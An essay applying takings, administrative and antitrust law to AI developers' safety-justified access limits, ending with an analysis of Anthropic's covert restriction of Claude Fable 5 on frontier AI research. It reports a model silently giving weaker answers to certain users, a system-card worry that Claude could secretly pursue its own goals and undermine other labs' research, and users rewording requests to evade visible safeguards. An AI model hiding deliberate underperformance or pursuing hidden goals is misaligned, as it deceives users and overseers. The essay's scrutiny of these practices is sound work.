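The takings cases suggest questions to ask about any safety measure that also benefits the company that adopted it. No single answer would settle whether the measure is a pretext.

| What the courts examined | Question for the developer | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What did the people who approved the rule write about competitors beforehand? | Careful executives may keep such remarks out of writing |
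| Size of the benefits | How much risk does the rule remove, and how much money does the company expect to make from it? | The company produces both estimates |
| Planning | Which alternatives did the company compare, and why did it reject those that burden fewer people? | Staff can write a thorough memo for a decision already made |
| Known parties | Did the company write the rule before it knew whom the rule would burden? | Broad wording can still be aimed at one competitor |
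| Sequence of events | Did the company cite safety only after other ways of stopping the same people had failed? | A new danger may have appeared in the meantime |

The question about known parties has to change when regulators apply it to companies instead of cities. An AI developer always knows that its rules will benefit at least itself, so it is more useful to ask whether it knew who would lose.

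Suppose a developer sells a service that finds flaws in software, and six smaller companies sell similar services built on the developer's model. The developer announces that, for safety reasons, only "approved partners" may use its next model to look for flaws. It approves several banks and hospitals but none of the six companies.

If the developer published its approval criteria before any of the six companies existed, it can't have written them to exclude those companies in particular, although it may have applied them unfairly. If it wrote the criteria a month after losing a large contract to one of them, the regulator should ask for the drafts. These might show that the sales department proposed the exclusion, or that an attacker had used one of the six services that same month, giving the developer a genuine reason to act then.

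The regulator would also ask what alternatives the developer considered. The developer could have offered the six companies supervised access, or given them the model a few weeks after the banks fixed their most serious flaws. If the safety team recommended supervised access and executives rejected it without giving a safety reason, the restriction looks more suspicious. New London's officials could at least point to the other plans they had reviewed.

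The size of each benefit is harder to judge. The developer might expect to win half of the six companies' customers, while its own safety team expects the rule to stop very few attacks because attackers can get similar models elsewhere. That would resemble the "incidental" public benefit that worried Kennedy. But the regulator can't measure revenue and prevented attacks in the same unit. If both benefits are substantial, the regulator can't tell from their sizes which one the developer cared about.

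### Whether the restriction fits the risk

Another group of takings cases lets a court judge a measure without deciding why officials adopted it. Local governments often grant building permits only if the owner gives something up, such as land for a path. An official could use the permit to get land that the government would otherwise have to buy. In response, the Supreme Court requires the government to show that it meets two tests of fit.

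In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission argued that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and would allow it only if the public could walk along the family's beach. The Court rejected the condition because it lacked an "essential nexus", or connection, to the blocked view. Letting people already on the beach walk past the house would not help people on the road see the ocean.

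*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality". Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply shop in Oregon and pave its car park. The city demanded creekside land for a public greenway and a strip for a cycle path. Both demands had some connection to the extra flooding and traffic that the larger shop might cause. But the city also had to make an individual assessment showing that its demands were related to the project's impact in both nature and extent. It could have reduced flooding by keeping the creekside land free of buildings, and it never explained why flood control required opening that land to the public.

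The Court extended these tests to general rules in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024). George Sheetz had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 before he could put a prefabricated house on his land in California. The county had set the fee by a schedule, without assessing how much traffic his house would add. The justices held unanimously that a condition is subject to review even if a legislature imposed it. They left open whether a fee for a whole class of properties must fit each property as closely as an individual demand. A framework's access rules raise the same question, because they usually apply to classes of customers.

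A regulator could use both tests on the developer in the example. If the developer refuses to approve any company that sells security products, the regulator should ask what those companies have to do with the danger, since most criminals don't run security businesses. The developer might answer that such companies pass the model's abilities on to users whom nobody has checked. That connection is real, but it is much stronger for a company that accepts anonymous customers than for one that serves 50 hospitals, so the developer should explain why it treats them alike.

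Suppose the developer lets the six companies back in, on condition that they send it complete records of how their customers use the model. The records would help the developer catch attackers, so the condition has a nexus to the risk. But if the developer's sales staff can read them, they will learn who their competitors' customers are and what those customers need. Catching attackers doesn't require giving sales staff access, just as preventing floods in Tigard didn't require a public greenway. A proportionate condition would limit the records to the safety team and set a date for deleting them.

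These tests can expose an excessive restriction without any evidence of bad faith, which is useful because a regulator may never see the messages that would reveal the motive. They can't identify a pretext by themselves, because a sincere safety team may write a clumsy rule that burdens too many people, and a company that wants to hurt a competitor may write one that fits the danger well. Poor fit is a good reason to ask for a narrower rule and some reason to look into the motive.

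### Why a developer is not like a city

In the New London case, the Supreme Court deferred to the choices of an elected government. Jacobs gives four justifications for that deference, and they apply poorly to AI developers. The first is federalism, the respect that federal courts owe to states, which doesn't extend to private companies. The second is the separation of powers between legislatures and courts, and the third is that legislatures are better placed to decide what the public needs. Neither justifies deferring to a developer, which has technical expertise but no public authority to decide what the public needs. The fourth is the difficulty of deciding what counts as a proper function of government, which doesn't arise when a company acts.

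A developer that restricts access is closer to Pfizer than to New London. In some ways its position is more suspicious than Pfizer's, because it both makes the decision and benefits from it. New London's planners were also a private body, but the city council approved their plan and gave them the power to carry it out. Kennedy was reassured by the public money, competing applicants and unknown tenants, but a developer may be unable to point to any of these. The company therefore shouldn't automatically get the presumption of good faith that he gave the city.

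Kelo and her neighbours also had a right to payment for their homes, while a company that loses access to a model usually gets nothing unless its contract provides for it. Even private companies that take land under public authority have to pay. WBI Energy Transmission, a pipeline company, could take land from North Dakota ranchers because it held an official certificate, according to Reason's *A Pipeline Company Seized Their Land* (2026). The ranchers settled over the price but incurred about $383,000 in costs. The Supreme Court is now considering whether the company must repay those costs. Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight* reports that the justices seemed inclined to apply federal law, which offers the ranchers less protection. A small company that loses access to a model might find a challenge just as hard to afford and have no compensation to recover.

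The comparison can also be unfair to developers. New London took other people's property, but a developer that limits access decides how others may use its own product. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and the Fifth Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses. Companies are also supposed to make money, so a developer's commercial gain proves much less than a gain for a mayor's friend would. A regulator who finds favouritism still needs another law, such as a ban on misleading statements, to order the developer to change its rule.

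The takings cases fit much better when a developer asks the government to turn the developer's own policy into a rule for everyone. Suppose a company with closed models persuades an agency to require strict weight security, which its open-weight competitors can't provide. The agency is then in New London's position and the company is in Pfizer's. Kennedy's questions for the agency would be whether it identified the danger before the company proposed the rule, considered alternatives, and asked other developers for theirs. The agency would need to record its answers, because the excluded developers could ask a court to review the rule.

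## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Judges in the takings cases never agreed on how to recognise a pretext. The Supreme Court gave a clearer answer in a 2019 dispute about the census, where it could compare a cabinet secretary's explanation with thousands of pages of his department's internal documents. Competition law is also useful, because courts and regulators often hear companies say that they restrict their rivals to protect the public.

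### The census citizenship question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted detailed citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. States, cities and advocacy groups sued because they feared that many households with noncitizens would not respond. An undercount of those households by 2% would have cost some states federal money.

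According to the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross began working to add a citizenship question to the census about a week after he took office, and nothing in the documents suggests he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Act. Commerce staff later suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the attorney general. Commerce staff and advisers contributed much of the Justice Department's letter requesting the data. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of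 getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

The Court found, by five votes to four, a "significant mismatch" between Ross's decision and his explanation. It saw nothing wrong with any single step, since a new secretary may take office with a policy in mind and look for allies. But together the steps persuaded the majority that Ross's only stated reason was contrived.

The Court held that Ross had weighed the evidence and chosen reasonably between imperfect ways of collecting the data, and it did not hold that the question was unlawful. It still sent the decision back so that the department could give a genuine explanation, and the government dropped the question within weeks. A regulator who had checked only whether Ross's choice was reasonable would have approved it.

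Courts rarely look this deeply into officials' motives. They normally judge an agency by the explanation it gave at the time and the documents it relied on, and they can't reject that explanation just because the agency also had unstated reasons. Anyone who wants to question officials about their thinking needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". An early clue came from Ross's second memo, filed after the lawsuits began. It revealed that he had considered adding the question long before the Justice Department's letter, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers demanded the missing documents, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record. The Court thought the trial judge had allowed a wider search for evidence too early, but accepted most of it because of what those pages contained.

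Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had wanted the question before he settled on a reason for it. He also warned that opponents can accuse almost any official of a hidden motive, which could turn court cases into endless searches through government files. Thomas relied heavily on the presumption that officials act properly, which doesn't extend to companies, but his worry about endless searches applies to them too. That is a good reason for a regulator to have some specific ground for suspicion before demanding a developer's internal messages.

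### Looking for a mismatch in a developer's records

A regulator with such a ground could compare a developer's explanation with its records in four steps:

1. Write down the reason that the developer gave when it announced the measure.
2. Find the earliest record in which anyone proposed the measure, and the earliest that mentions the stated reason.
3. Find out whether the safety staff asked for the measure or someone else asked them to support it.
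4. Check how the safety staff responded to other ways of dealing with the same danger.

The developer from the previous section that shut six smaller security companies out of its next model might announce that its safety team had asked for the restriction. But its records might show that the sales department proposed the restriction in March, and that the legal department declined to sponsor it. They might also show that the safety team made its request in June, using text the sales department had drafted, and ignored an engineer's suggestion of supervised access. The mismatch between the announcement and the records would be much like the one in the census case.

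If the safety team had warned about the six companies in February, the sales department's enthusiasm would be much weaker evidence of pretext. The developer would then have had an unstated commercial reason alongside the genuine one it announced, and the Supreme Court treats an unstated second reason as normal in government. The comparison can expose a stated reason that played no real part in a decision, but it can't determine how much a genuine reason mattered.

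This test also depends on what staff wrote down. Ross's staff were fairly candid in their messages, but a developer's lawyers who have read the census decision might advise executives to get a risk assessment from the safety team before anyone else mentions the idea in writing.

### The doctors' boycott of chiropractors

American competition law has had to deal with decisions made for both sincere and commercial reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of the justification offered. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement helps or harms competition.

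In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, set up a Committee on Quackery to oppose chiropractors. The AMA's code of ethics already barred doctors from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners", so when the AMA called chiropractic an unscientific cult in 1966, doctors could no longer refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them or teach at their colleges. Four chiropractors sued the AMA over these restrictions.

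In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a federal appeals court in Chicago created a special defence. If the chiropractors showed that the AMA's boycott had restricted competition, the AMA could still win by proving four things about its concern for scientific patient care. The court later upheld the trial judge's findings on those four points (Manion, 1990).

| What the AMA had to prove | What the trial judge found | Did the AMA prove it? |
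|---|---|---|
| Its concern was genuine | It was also attacking other unscientific treatments, including a supposed cancer drug | Yes, though the judge had doubts |
| Its concern was objectively reasonable | The committee had evidence that chiropractors treated some back injuries better than doctors did, and its members did not have open minds | No |
| This concern was its dominant motive | Economic motives were present too, but did not dominate | Yes |
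| It could not have met the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less | It gave no evidence that it had tried public education or anything similar | No |

The AMA therefore satisfied both tests of motive and still lost. It satisfied them despite an internal memo that described the goal as the containment and, ultimately, "the elimination of chiropractic". The memo also suggested that part of the campaign might weaken the chiropractors' argument that the AMA was simply protecting doctors' incomes. Another judge might easily have read the memo as proof of a commercial motive. Such messages are often ambiguous, because people who honestly believe that a competitor is dangerous also tend to want it gone.

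The finding that the AMA lacked a reasonable basis for the boycott was easier to defend. The trial judge only had to decide whether the AMA's evidence justified boycotting the whole profession, and she said repeatedly that she was not deciding whether chiropractic was good medicine. A developer's safety team could make the same mistake as the AMA if it collected reports of criminals misusing a model through security companies but ignored evidence that most of those companies vet their customers.

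The defence has doubtful authority today. Manion acknowledged that three later Supreme Court decisions might have undermined it, and left the matter open because the AMA had lost anyway. The court also designed it for doctors, so an AI developer could not count on it. But the four questions are still a good way to separate issues that regulators tend to treat as one.

### When courts refuse to hear the safety argument

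The Supreme Court had been much stricter with engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do cheap, inferior work that might make bridges and buildings dangerous. The trial judge rejected this defence without finding out whether it was true.

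The Supreme Court agreed with him. In the opinion, reproduced by Justia, it accepted that price competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But the rule of reason considers only an agreement's effect on competition, and an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption. The Court added that a single engineer could still refuse to discuss prices, but the society was wrong to impose its view of the drawbacks and benefits on every customer. The society could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

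European judges gave a similar answer to a company acting alone. Hilti, a Liechtenstein toolmaker, dominated the market for nail guns and their cartridges, and made it hard for customers to buy its cartridges without also buying its nails. When the European Commission fined it in 1987, Hilti said that competitors' nails were unsafe. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), the EU's lower court said that Britain, where the competitors sold their nails, had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them. Hilti had never asked those authorities to act, and the court said it was not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it considered them dangerous.

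Under the reasoning in both cases, a court need not decide whether the company was sincere, or even whether the danger was real, which makes the reasoning easy to apply and hard to manipulate. But it fits severe AI risks poorly, because there may be no authority to take the problem to. British officials could have banned a dangerous nail, whereas a developer that learns a customer is building a powerful hacking service may find that no agency can act until the service causes harm.

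Hilti's silence is still a useful clue for AI regulators. If a developer really believes that a competitor's product could help attackers, it has good reason to warn the government, or at least the competitor, and a regulator can ask when it did so. The developer may have an innocent reason for saying nothing, such as a fear of revealing a flaw, but there is more reason for suspicion if it told only its own sales staff about the danger.

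### A security defence that succeeded

Safety arguments do sometimes win. Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 because iPhone users could get apps only from Apple's own store, where Apple reviewed each app and took a commission of up to 30% on sales. A federal appeals court ruled for Apple on these antitrust claims in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), using a method in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

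1. Epic had to show that Apple's rules substantially harmed competition, and it did.
2. Apple then had to show a legitimate benefit. It showed that the rules improved security and privacy, and that they secured payment for the use of its technology.
3. Epic then had to show that Apple could get virtually the same benefits in a less restrictive way, without significantly higher costs.

Epic failed at the third step. It proposed a system like the one on Macs, where users can install apps from outside the App Store after a security check. It did not persuade the courts that this would protect iPhone users just as well, or explain how Apple would still get paid for its technology. Epic lost on this point despite candid internal messages from Apple, including one in which a fraud specialist compared the company's defences against bad apps to a plastic butter knife at a gunfight.

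Many people choose an iPhone over an Android phone because they think it is safer, so the court could treat security as part of the competition between the two. The engineers, unlike Apple, had wanted to stop customers from making that kind of choice.

An AI developer could use Apple's argument to defend safeguards that its customers value, such as those that keep a bank's data from leaking. It would have more trouble defending measures against biological weapons, because most of the people those measures protect will never buy the product. The most important public reason for a restriction may therefore be the hardest to use in an American antitrust case.

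The Chicago and California cases also differ in who had to prove what. The AMA had to show that no milder measure would work, offered no evidence and lost. Epic had to show that a milder measure existed, and it also lost. When a question is this hard to settle, the side with the burden of proof will often lose. A small company that loses access to a model can't test whether supervised access would be just as safe, but the developer can. A regulator that can choose who bears the burden should therefore follow the AMA case and ask the developer to prove that milder measures would fail.

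### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, a pop-up that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them for advertising. Developers objected because tracking paid for many free apps. Apple sells advertising too, so a measure that protected users' privacy could also help its own business.

The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. In the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, it accepted that the pop-up probably benefited users' privacy and that Apple could protect them more than the law required. It objected to how Apple had designed the system, which it found neither necessary nor proportionate:

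- The consent that users gave through Apple's pop-up was not valid under French privacy law, so developers had to ask again with a second pop-up of their own.
- A user could refuse tracking once, but had to agree to it twice.
- Apple at first did not ask users of its own apps for consent. It later added a single pop-up for itself, while other developers still needed two.

The rules hurt small developers most, because large platforms such as Meta and Google could draw on data of their own.

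The authority consulted France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, which advised that small changes would remove the needless complexity and keep the privacy protection. That made it hard for Apple to argue that privacy required the design. An AI regulator could similarly ask government model testers whether a narrower restriction would stop the same attacks.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached much the same conclusion in December and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple held a "super-dominant position" through its App Store. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority imposed EUR 98.6 million fine against Apple* reports that Apple had imposed the double request on its commercial partners unilaterally, and that the authority considered it disproportionate and harmful to them. *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, a note by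 the law firm Portolano Cavallo, reports that the rules also let Apple collect more valuable data than other developers could, which benefited its own advertising business.

Both decisions could change on appeal. Apple said it would appeal the Italian one and defended its "strong privacy protections" (TechCentral.ie, *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*, 2025). Its French appeal was still pending in April 2026, when a Paris court refused to exclude the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, according to an online case record, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

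Regulators can compare how a developer treats itself and how it treats others, as in the Apple example, without needing internal emails. If the developer in the example excludes the six companies for failing to vet their customers, but lets its own security service use the new model for customers it has never vetted, it is applying its safety standard only to competitors. It might justify the difference, for instance by saying that it monitors its own service more closely than it can monitor anyone else's. But it would have to show that the monitoring exists and explain why the six companies could not accept it too.

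The method is slow. The associations complained in October 2020, and the French authority first refused to suspend the system, then decided the case more than four years after the complaint. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The decisions also rest on EU rules for dominant companies, and because several companies sell frontier models, an authority might find that none of them is dominant. The developer could then restrict access without breaking those rules, and the regulator could use the comparison only to decide how far to trust the developer's explanation.

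### Whether developers may agree to pause

A company is usually freer to act alone than with its competitors. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to pause part of its training in August 2026. But in June, Anthropic had suggested that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and such an arrangement could break American competition law.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a pause agreement is, in form, a promise by competitors not to make or release products. Courts normally treat limits on output like price-fixing and condemn them per se. A court that did so here would never consider whether the companies were worried about a catastrophe. Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject their safety argument, as the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United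 States* (1978).

The legal risk depends on the design. Under a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead analyses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, because the companies have not made an agreement. It is highest if they sign a formal contract to stop. A version between these two would have each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal contract to stop, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

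Companies can't easily reduce the legal risk without weakening the pause. A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats. A cartel needs the same things, and a prosecutor would use them as evidence of an agreement.

A safety promise in OpenAI's charter could run into this problem. If a careful competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance. At that point the promise might become an agreement to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

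Suspicion of a joint pause is reasonable because the leading companies could keep selling their existing models, save the cost of training new ones, and delay a competitor that was about to catch up. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, examined Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" under EU law. In a summary of his article, he distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies, and he thinks talks on common standards may be possible if they don't keep newcomers out. A regulator could check whether an agreed pause applies only to models that fail a test, who runs the test, what ends the pause, and whether a smaller company may keep working towards the level the leaders have already reached.

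Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Developers may ask for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, even when the result would hurt competition, as Manion explained in the AMA case. As a smaller step, Congress could amend a statute that already gives joint research projects some protection but excludes agreements to limit output. The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old version in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into replacing it. Guidance would offer limited protection, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, could still sue.

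This uncertainty gives developers another possible pretext. A company that doesn't want to slow down can say that its lawyers won't allow a joint pause. But companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would apply the law to it, through a procedure called a business review. A regulator could ask a developer that cites antitrust law whether it has requested a review. If the developer has spent a year calling for a coordinated pause without requesting one, antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle.

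### Which test works when motives are mixed

The tests differ in how well they cope with mixed motives and with records that staff wrote for an audience.

| Test | With mixed motives | With polished records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation match the record? (census) | Finds only a reason that played no real part | Weak, because staff can write the right memo first |
| Was safety the dominant motive? (AMA) | Gives an answer, but one that another judge could reverse | Weak |
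| Was the concern reasonable on the evidence? (AMA) | Works | Fairly strong if outsiders have evidence of their own |
| Would a milder measure do about as well? (AMA, Epic) | Works | Strong if an independent expert can judge the alternatives |
| Does the company follow the same rule itself? (Apple's prompt) | Works | Strong, because the company's products and customers can show the difference |

A developer with mixed motives will usually pass the census test. Asking which motive was dominant isn't much better, because the people who make a company's decisions can have different motives, as the members of Southold's town council did, and the regulator's answer will depend on what the minutes record.

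A better test is what the developer does when safety and profit conflict. The AMA's attacks on other treatments helped convince the judge that it cared about science. Similarly, a developer that applies its access rule to a large customer and loses the sale gives better evidence of sincerity than any memo. If it waives the rule for large customers that don't compete with it, the regulator has a reason to look further.

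For most decisions about access, then, the regulator should begin with fit and equal treatment. In the case of the six security companies, it could ask the developer to prove that supervised access would let through more attacks, have government testers check the answer, and compare how the developer treats the companies with how it treats its own service. If supervised access worked about as well, the developer could adopt it without admitting anything, which might make a years-long fight less likely.

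These tests can also go wrong. "About as well" is a dangerous standard if the difference that remains is a small chance of catastrophe, and a regulator eager to help competitors may underestimate that chance. As with the tests of fit from the takings cases, neither a good result nor a poor one proves whether the stated reason is sincere.

Motive still matters if the regulator wants to penalise a false explanation, for instance under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Internal messages can then be decisive, as they were in a later stage of Apple's dispute with Epic. The trial judge had ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple responded by charging a 27% commission on those purchases and showing users a warning screen before they left the app. An employee who helped write the warning, which looked like consumer protection, had remarked that the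 words "external website" sounded scary, "so execs will love it". In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order, and an appeals court upheld that finding in December. She saw the message only because she had ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents, more than three years after the employee wrote it. A regulator that suspects a false explanation should therefore order the developer to preserve its messages at once, even if it doesn't yet have strong enough grounds to read them.

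## Applying the tests to Claude Fable 5's limits on AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much its newest model would help people build competing models, and within two days it apologised for how it had done so. Most of the relevant evidence is public, apart from the company's internal discussions, so a regulator could assess much of this case before demanding internal messages.

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department soon placed both under export controls.

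### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic's launch announcement listed three subjects on which the company limited Fable: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for risky requests. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the 319-page safety report for the two models, disclosed a fourth restriction that the announcement didn't mention. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were the software for the first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of the chips.

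Anthropic rewrote this part of the card on June 11, so a reviewer needs the original wording. The software developer Willison (2026) had copied it the day before in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Under that wording, Fable would keep answering these requests, but less effectively and without the user seeing any change. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or using extra training that changes only a small part of the model. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

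That estimate is easy to confuse with a larger one in the launch announcement, where Anthropic wrote that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The larger figure describes the visible safeguards, and it counts sessions rather than traffic, so the two can't be compared directly. The revised card gives no new estimate for the limits on AI research.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical barrier would avoid helping the people most willing to break that rule. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) attributed the downgrades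 to "national security concerns", which fits the cyber and biology limits better than the limits on AI research.

### The objections and the apology

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He expected the technology to advance anyway and the imbalance of power to grow.

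Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Customers who connect their own software to the model would get a refusal that gave the reason.

The critics objected to two decisions, to restrict the model and to hide the restriction. Anthropic apologised only for hiding it. Lambert's complaint covers both decisions. Howard's is mainly about the restriction itself, and it applies just as well now that Anthropic tells users about it.

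### Whether the framework and the evidence support a restriction

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats automated research as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met neither condition. Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The company also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

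No threshold in the framework therefore required the restriction. Anthropic cited a passage on "acceleration dynamics" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published under the policy in February. That passage is in a chapter on general considerations, separate from the chapters on the four risks. In the same report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It listed monitoring the model's research abilities and checking it for dangerous goals as protections against that risk, but did not mention limiting customers.

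A company can take precautions that its framework doesn't require, and often should. But no test result under the framework led to this restriction, so Anthropic has to defend it separately.

The evidence of danger is real but modest. Anthropic found that AI was meaningfully boosting the company's work, mostly in engineering, but was well short of doubling its overall progress. The company withheld most of its internal measurements, partly for competitive reasons. In one published test, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The table gives the average speed-up when Anthropic reran the test in June.

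| Model | Average speed-up in training |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 69.6 times |
| Mythos Preview | 60.8 times |
| Opus 4.7 | 50.7 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 32.6 times |

Opus 4.7 was already generally available, so on this measure a competitor who lost Fable's help could still get most of the benefit from an older model. Even Opus 4.8, which answers the flagged requests, seems more capable than its score suggests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

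METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities. METR wanted more time and information to answer confidently.

METR had also examined Anthropic's February report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating. This helps Anthropic in one way, because the danger may be greater than the company claimed, which would make caution easier to justify. But it also gives a regulator less reason to accept Anthropic's own assessment of this risk, whether the company uses it to justify a release or a restriction.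 Neither piece of METR's work tested whether a less careful competitor would gain much from Fable.

The restriction also fits its stated reason poorly. Anthropic was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but its classifiers screened requests by subject. A developer with better safeguards than Anthropic's would have lost the same help as a reckless one.

The limits better fit another danger described in the system card, that Claude could secretly pursue goals of its own and undermine research at other AI companies that rely on it. Anthropic can't watch for this as closely at another company as it can at its own, however careful the other company is. It counted the limits as one protection against this danger but did not give the danger as its reason for adopting them. In February, it expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6 but apparently planned no similar limit.

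### Who gained and who kept using the model

Anthropic was the obvious beneficiary of the limits, because competitors would get less help from what it considered the best model on general release. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the purpose simply as keeping rivals from using the model for work that might help them train frontier models. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, according to Goldman, and investors care how easily competitors can catch up. That gave the company a motive, but it would have had the same motive for almost any successful product decision that month.

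The restriction could have had a large competitive effect even though it applied to a small share of traffic, because very few organisations train frontier models and it could have affected most of them. The small share also means that Anthropic gave up little revenue, so its willingness to turn this business away is weak evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic kept the restricted use for itself, just as Apple did not have to follow its own rule on tracking prompts. To find examples of the model's mistakes, Anthropic drew on 886 records of its staff's everyday work with a nearly final version.

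Anthropic can partly explain the difference by its closer monitoring of its own staff. But monitoring protects against a misbehaving model, while the stated worry was the pace of AI development, which Anthropic increases whenever it uses the model to speed up its own research. Anthropic therefore has to argue that faster progress is less dangerous there than elsewhere because its safeguards are better, and in making that comparison it was judging its competitors.

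Anthropic's own analysis also gives some support to Howard's point about power. In the February report, Anthropic warned that automated research under human control "could disrupt the balance of power" within and between countries. Leaving the ability to automate research with one company might do that, as might spreading it widely.

### Whether a milder restriction would have worked

For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic offered or planned "trusted access", which lets vetted organisations use the model without some safeguards. The launch announcement mentioned no such programme for AI research. Anthropic could have given similar access to university researchers, or to developers who showed that their own safeguards were good enough. Competitors would understandably refuse to show Anthropic their security arrangements and research plans, but an outside organisation could review these and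 tell Anthropic only whether each competitor had passed.

Anthropic could also have looked for the few accounts that were training frontier models and dealt with them individually. It had just begun requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models, including traffic from business customers. It promised to use those records only for safety, so this option depended on whether keeping Fable from competitors counted as safety or as enforcement of a commercial term. A regulator could learn something from how Anthropic's lawyers answered that question.

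Both alternatives have drawbacks. A developer determined to break the terms of service could spread its work over many accounts, and vetting takes time. These drawbacks are reasons to expect some restriction to remain, but they don't explain why a well-protected developer should have had no way to apply.

### The case for hiding it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it preferred hidden limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so a developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so launch quickly with very few mistakes.

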